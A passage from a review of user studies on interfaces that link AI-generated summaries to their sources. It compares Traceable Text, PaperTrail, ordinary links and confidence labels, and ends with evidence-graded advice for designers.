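Of these four studies, only *Traceable Text*, by Kambhamettu and colleagues, gave people material with known errors, let them check it against the source and counted the right answers. Warren and colleagues also used answers they knew to be wrong, but their participants had no source to read. The experiment by Kim and colleagues with ordinary links, described earlier, meets the same standard as *Traceable Text*, but its effect was much smaller. The links lowered agreement with wrong answers by six to ten percentage points.

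Part of the reason may be that participants in *Traceable Text* had the source on the same screen and could reach the passage by moving the mouse, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants had to open a web page and search it. But the studies also differed in their questions and participants, and nobody has yet compared phrase links, hover quotations and numbered notes on the same faulty summaries.

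Users' confidence and their ratings of accuracy can mislead a designer. A company that tested Traceable Text by asking users how confident they felt would have found no effect, although correct answers rose more than fivefold. One that tested confidence labels by asking how accurate the answers seemed would have seen higher ratings for answers labeled high confidence, whether or not they were right.

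### Advice for designers

The best-supported advice is to show the source beside the summary and highlight the passage for each phrase. This advice rests on one experiment with 20 people and short medical notes, but the effect was large. Where the source is structured data, software should copy the figures, because the models almost always chose the right field and a copied figure can't be mistyped. There is also fair evidence against replacing a source with a confidence label, since the label changes people's impressions whether or not the answer is right.

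Other advice is plausible but untested:

- **Start simple and show more on request.** PaperTrail's users complained of clutter and delay, but the researchers didn't test a lighter version.
- **Quote enough context.** Interviewees liked excerpts and reviewers asked for hover previews. Neither group had to find an error with one.
- **Show what the summary leaves out.** Traceable Text can highlight the covered passages and PaperTrail lists omitted claims. Neither experiment measured whether people found more omissions.
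- **Put the most detail on the claims that matter most.** This fits how reviewers say they work, though the opioid letter shows that an unimportant-looking citation can do harm.

Marks that flag claims as unsupported need the most caution. In the earlier 40-claim example, the judge model would flag about six claims in a summary with two bad ones, and about five of the six would be false alarms. Readers who see that many may start ignoring the marks. Partly for this reason, PaperTrail's designers set a permissive threshold for its warnings, which lets more unsupported statements through. Readers may also assume that an unmarked claim has been checked, much as one of Warren and colleagues' interviewees took high confidence to mean that the system had done the checking. If a mark opens the relevant passage, the reader can at least dismiss a false alarm in seconds.
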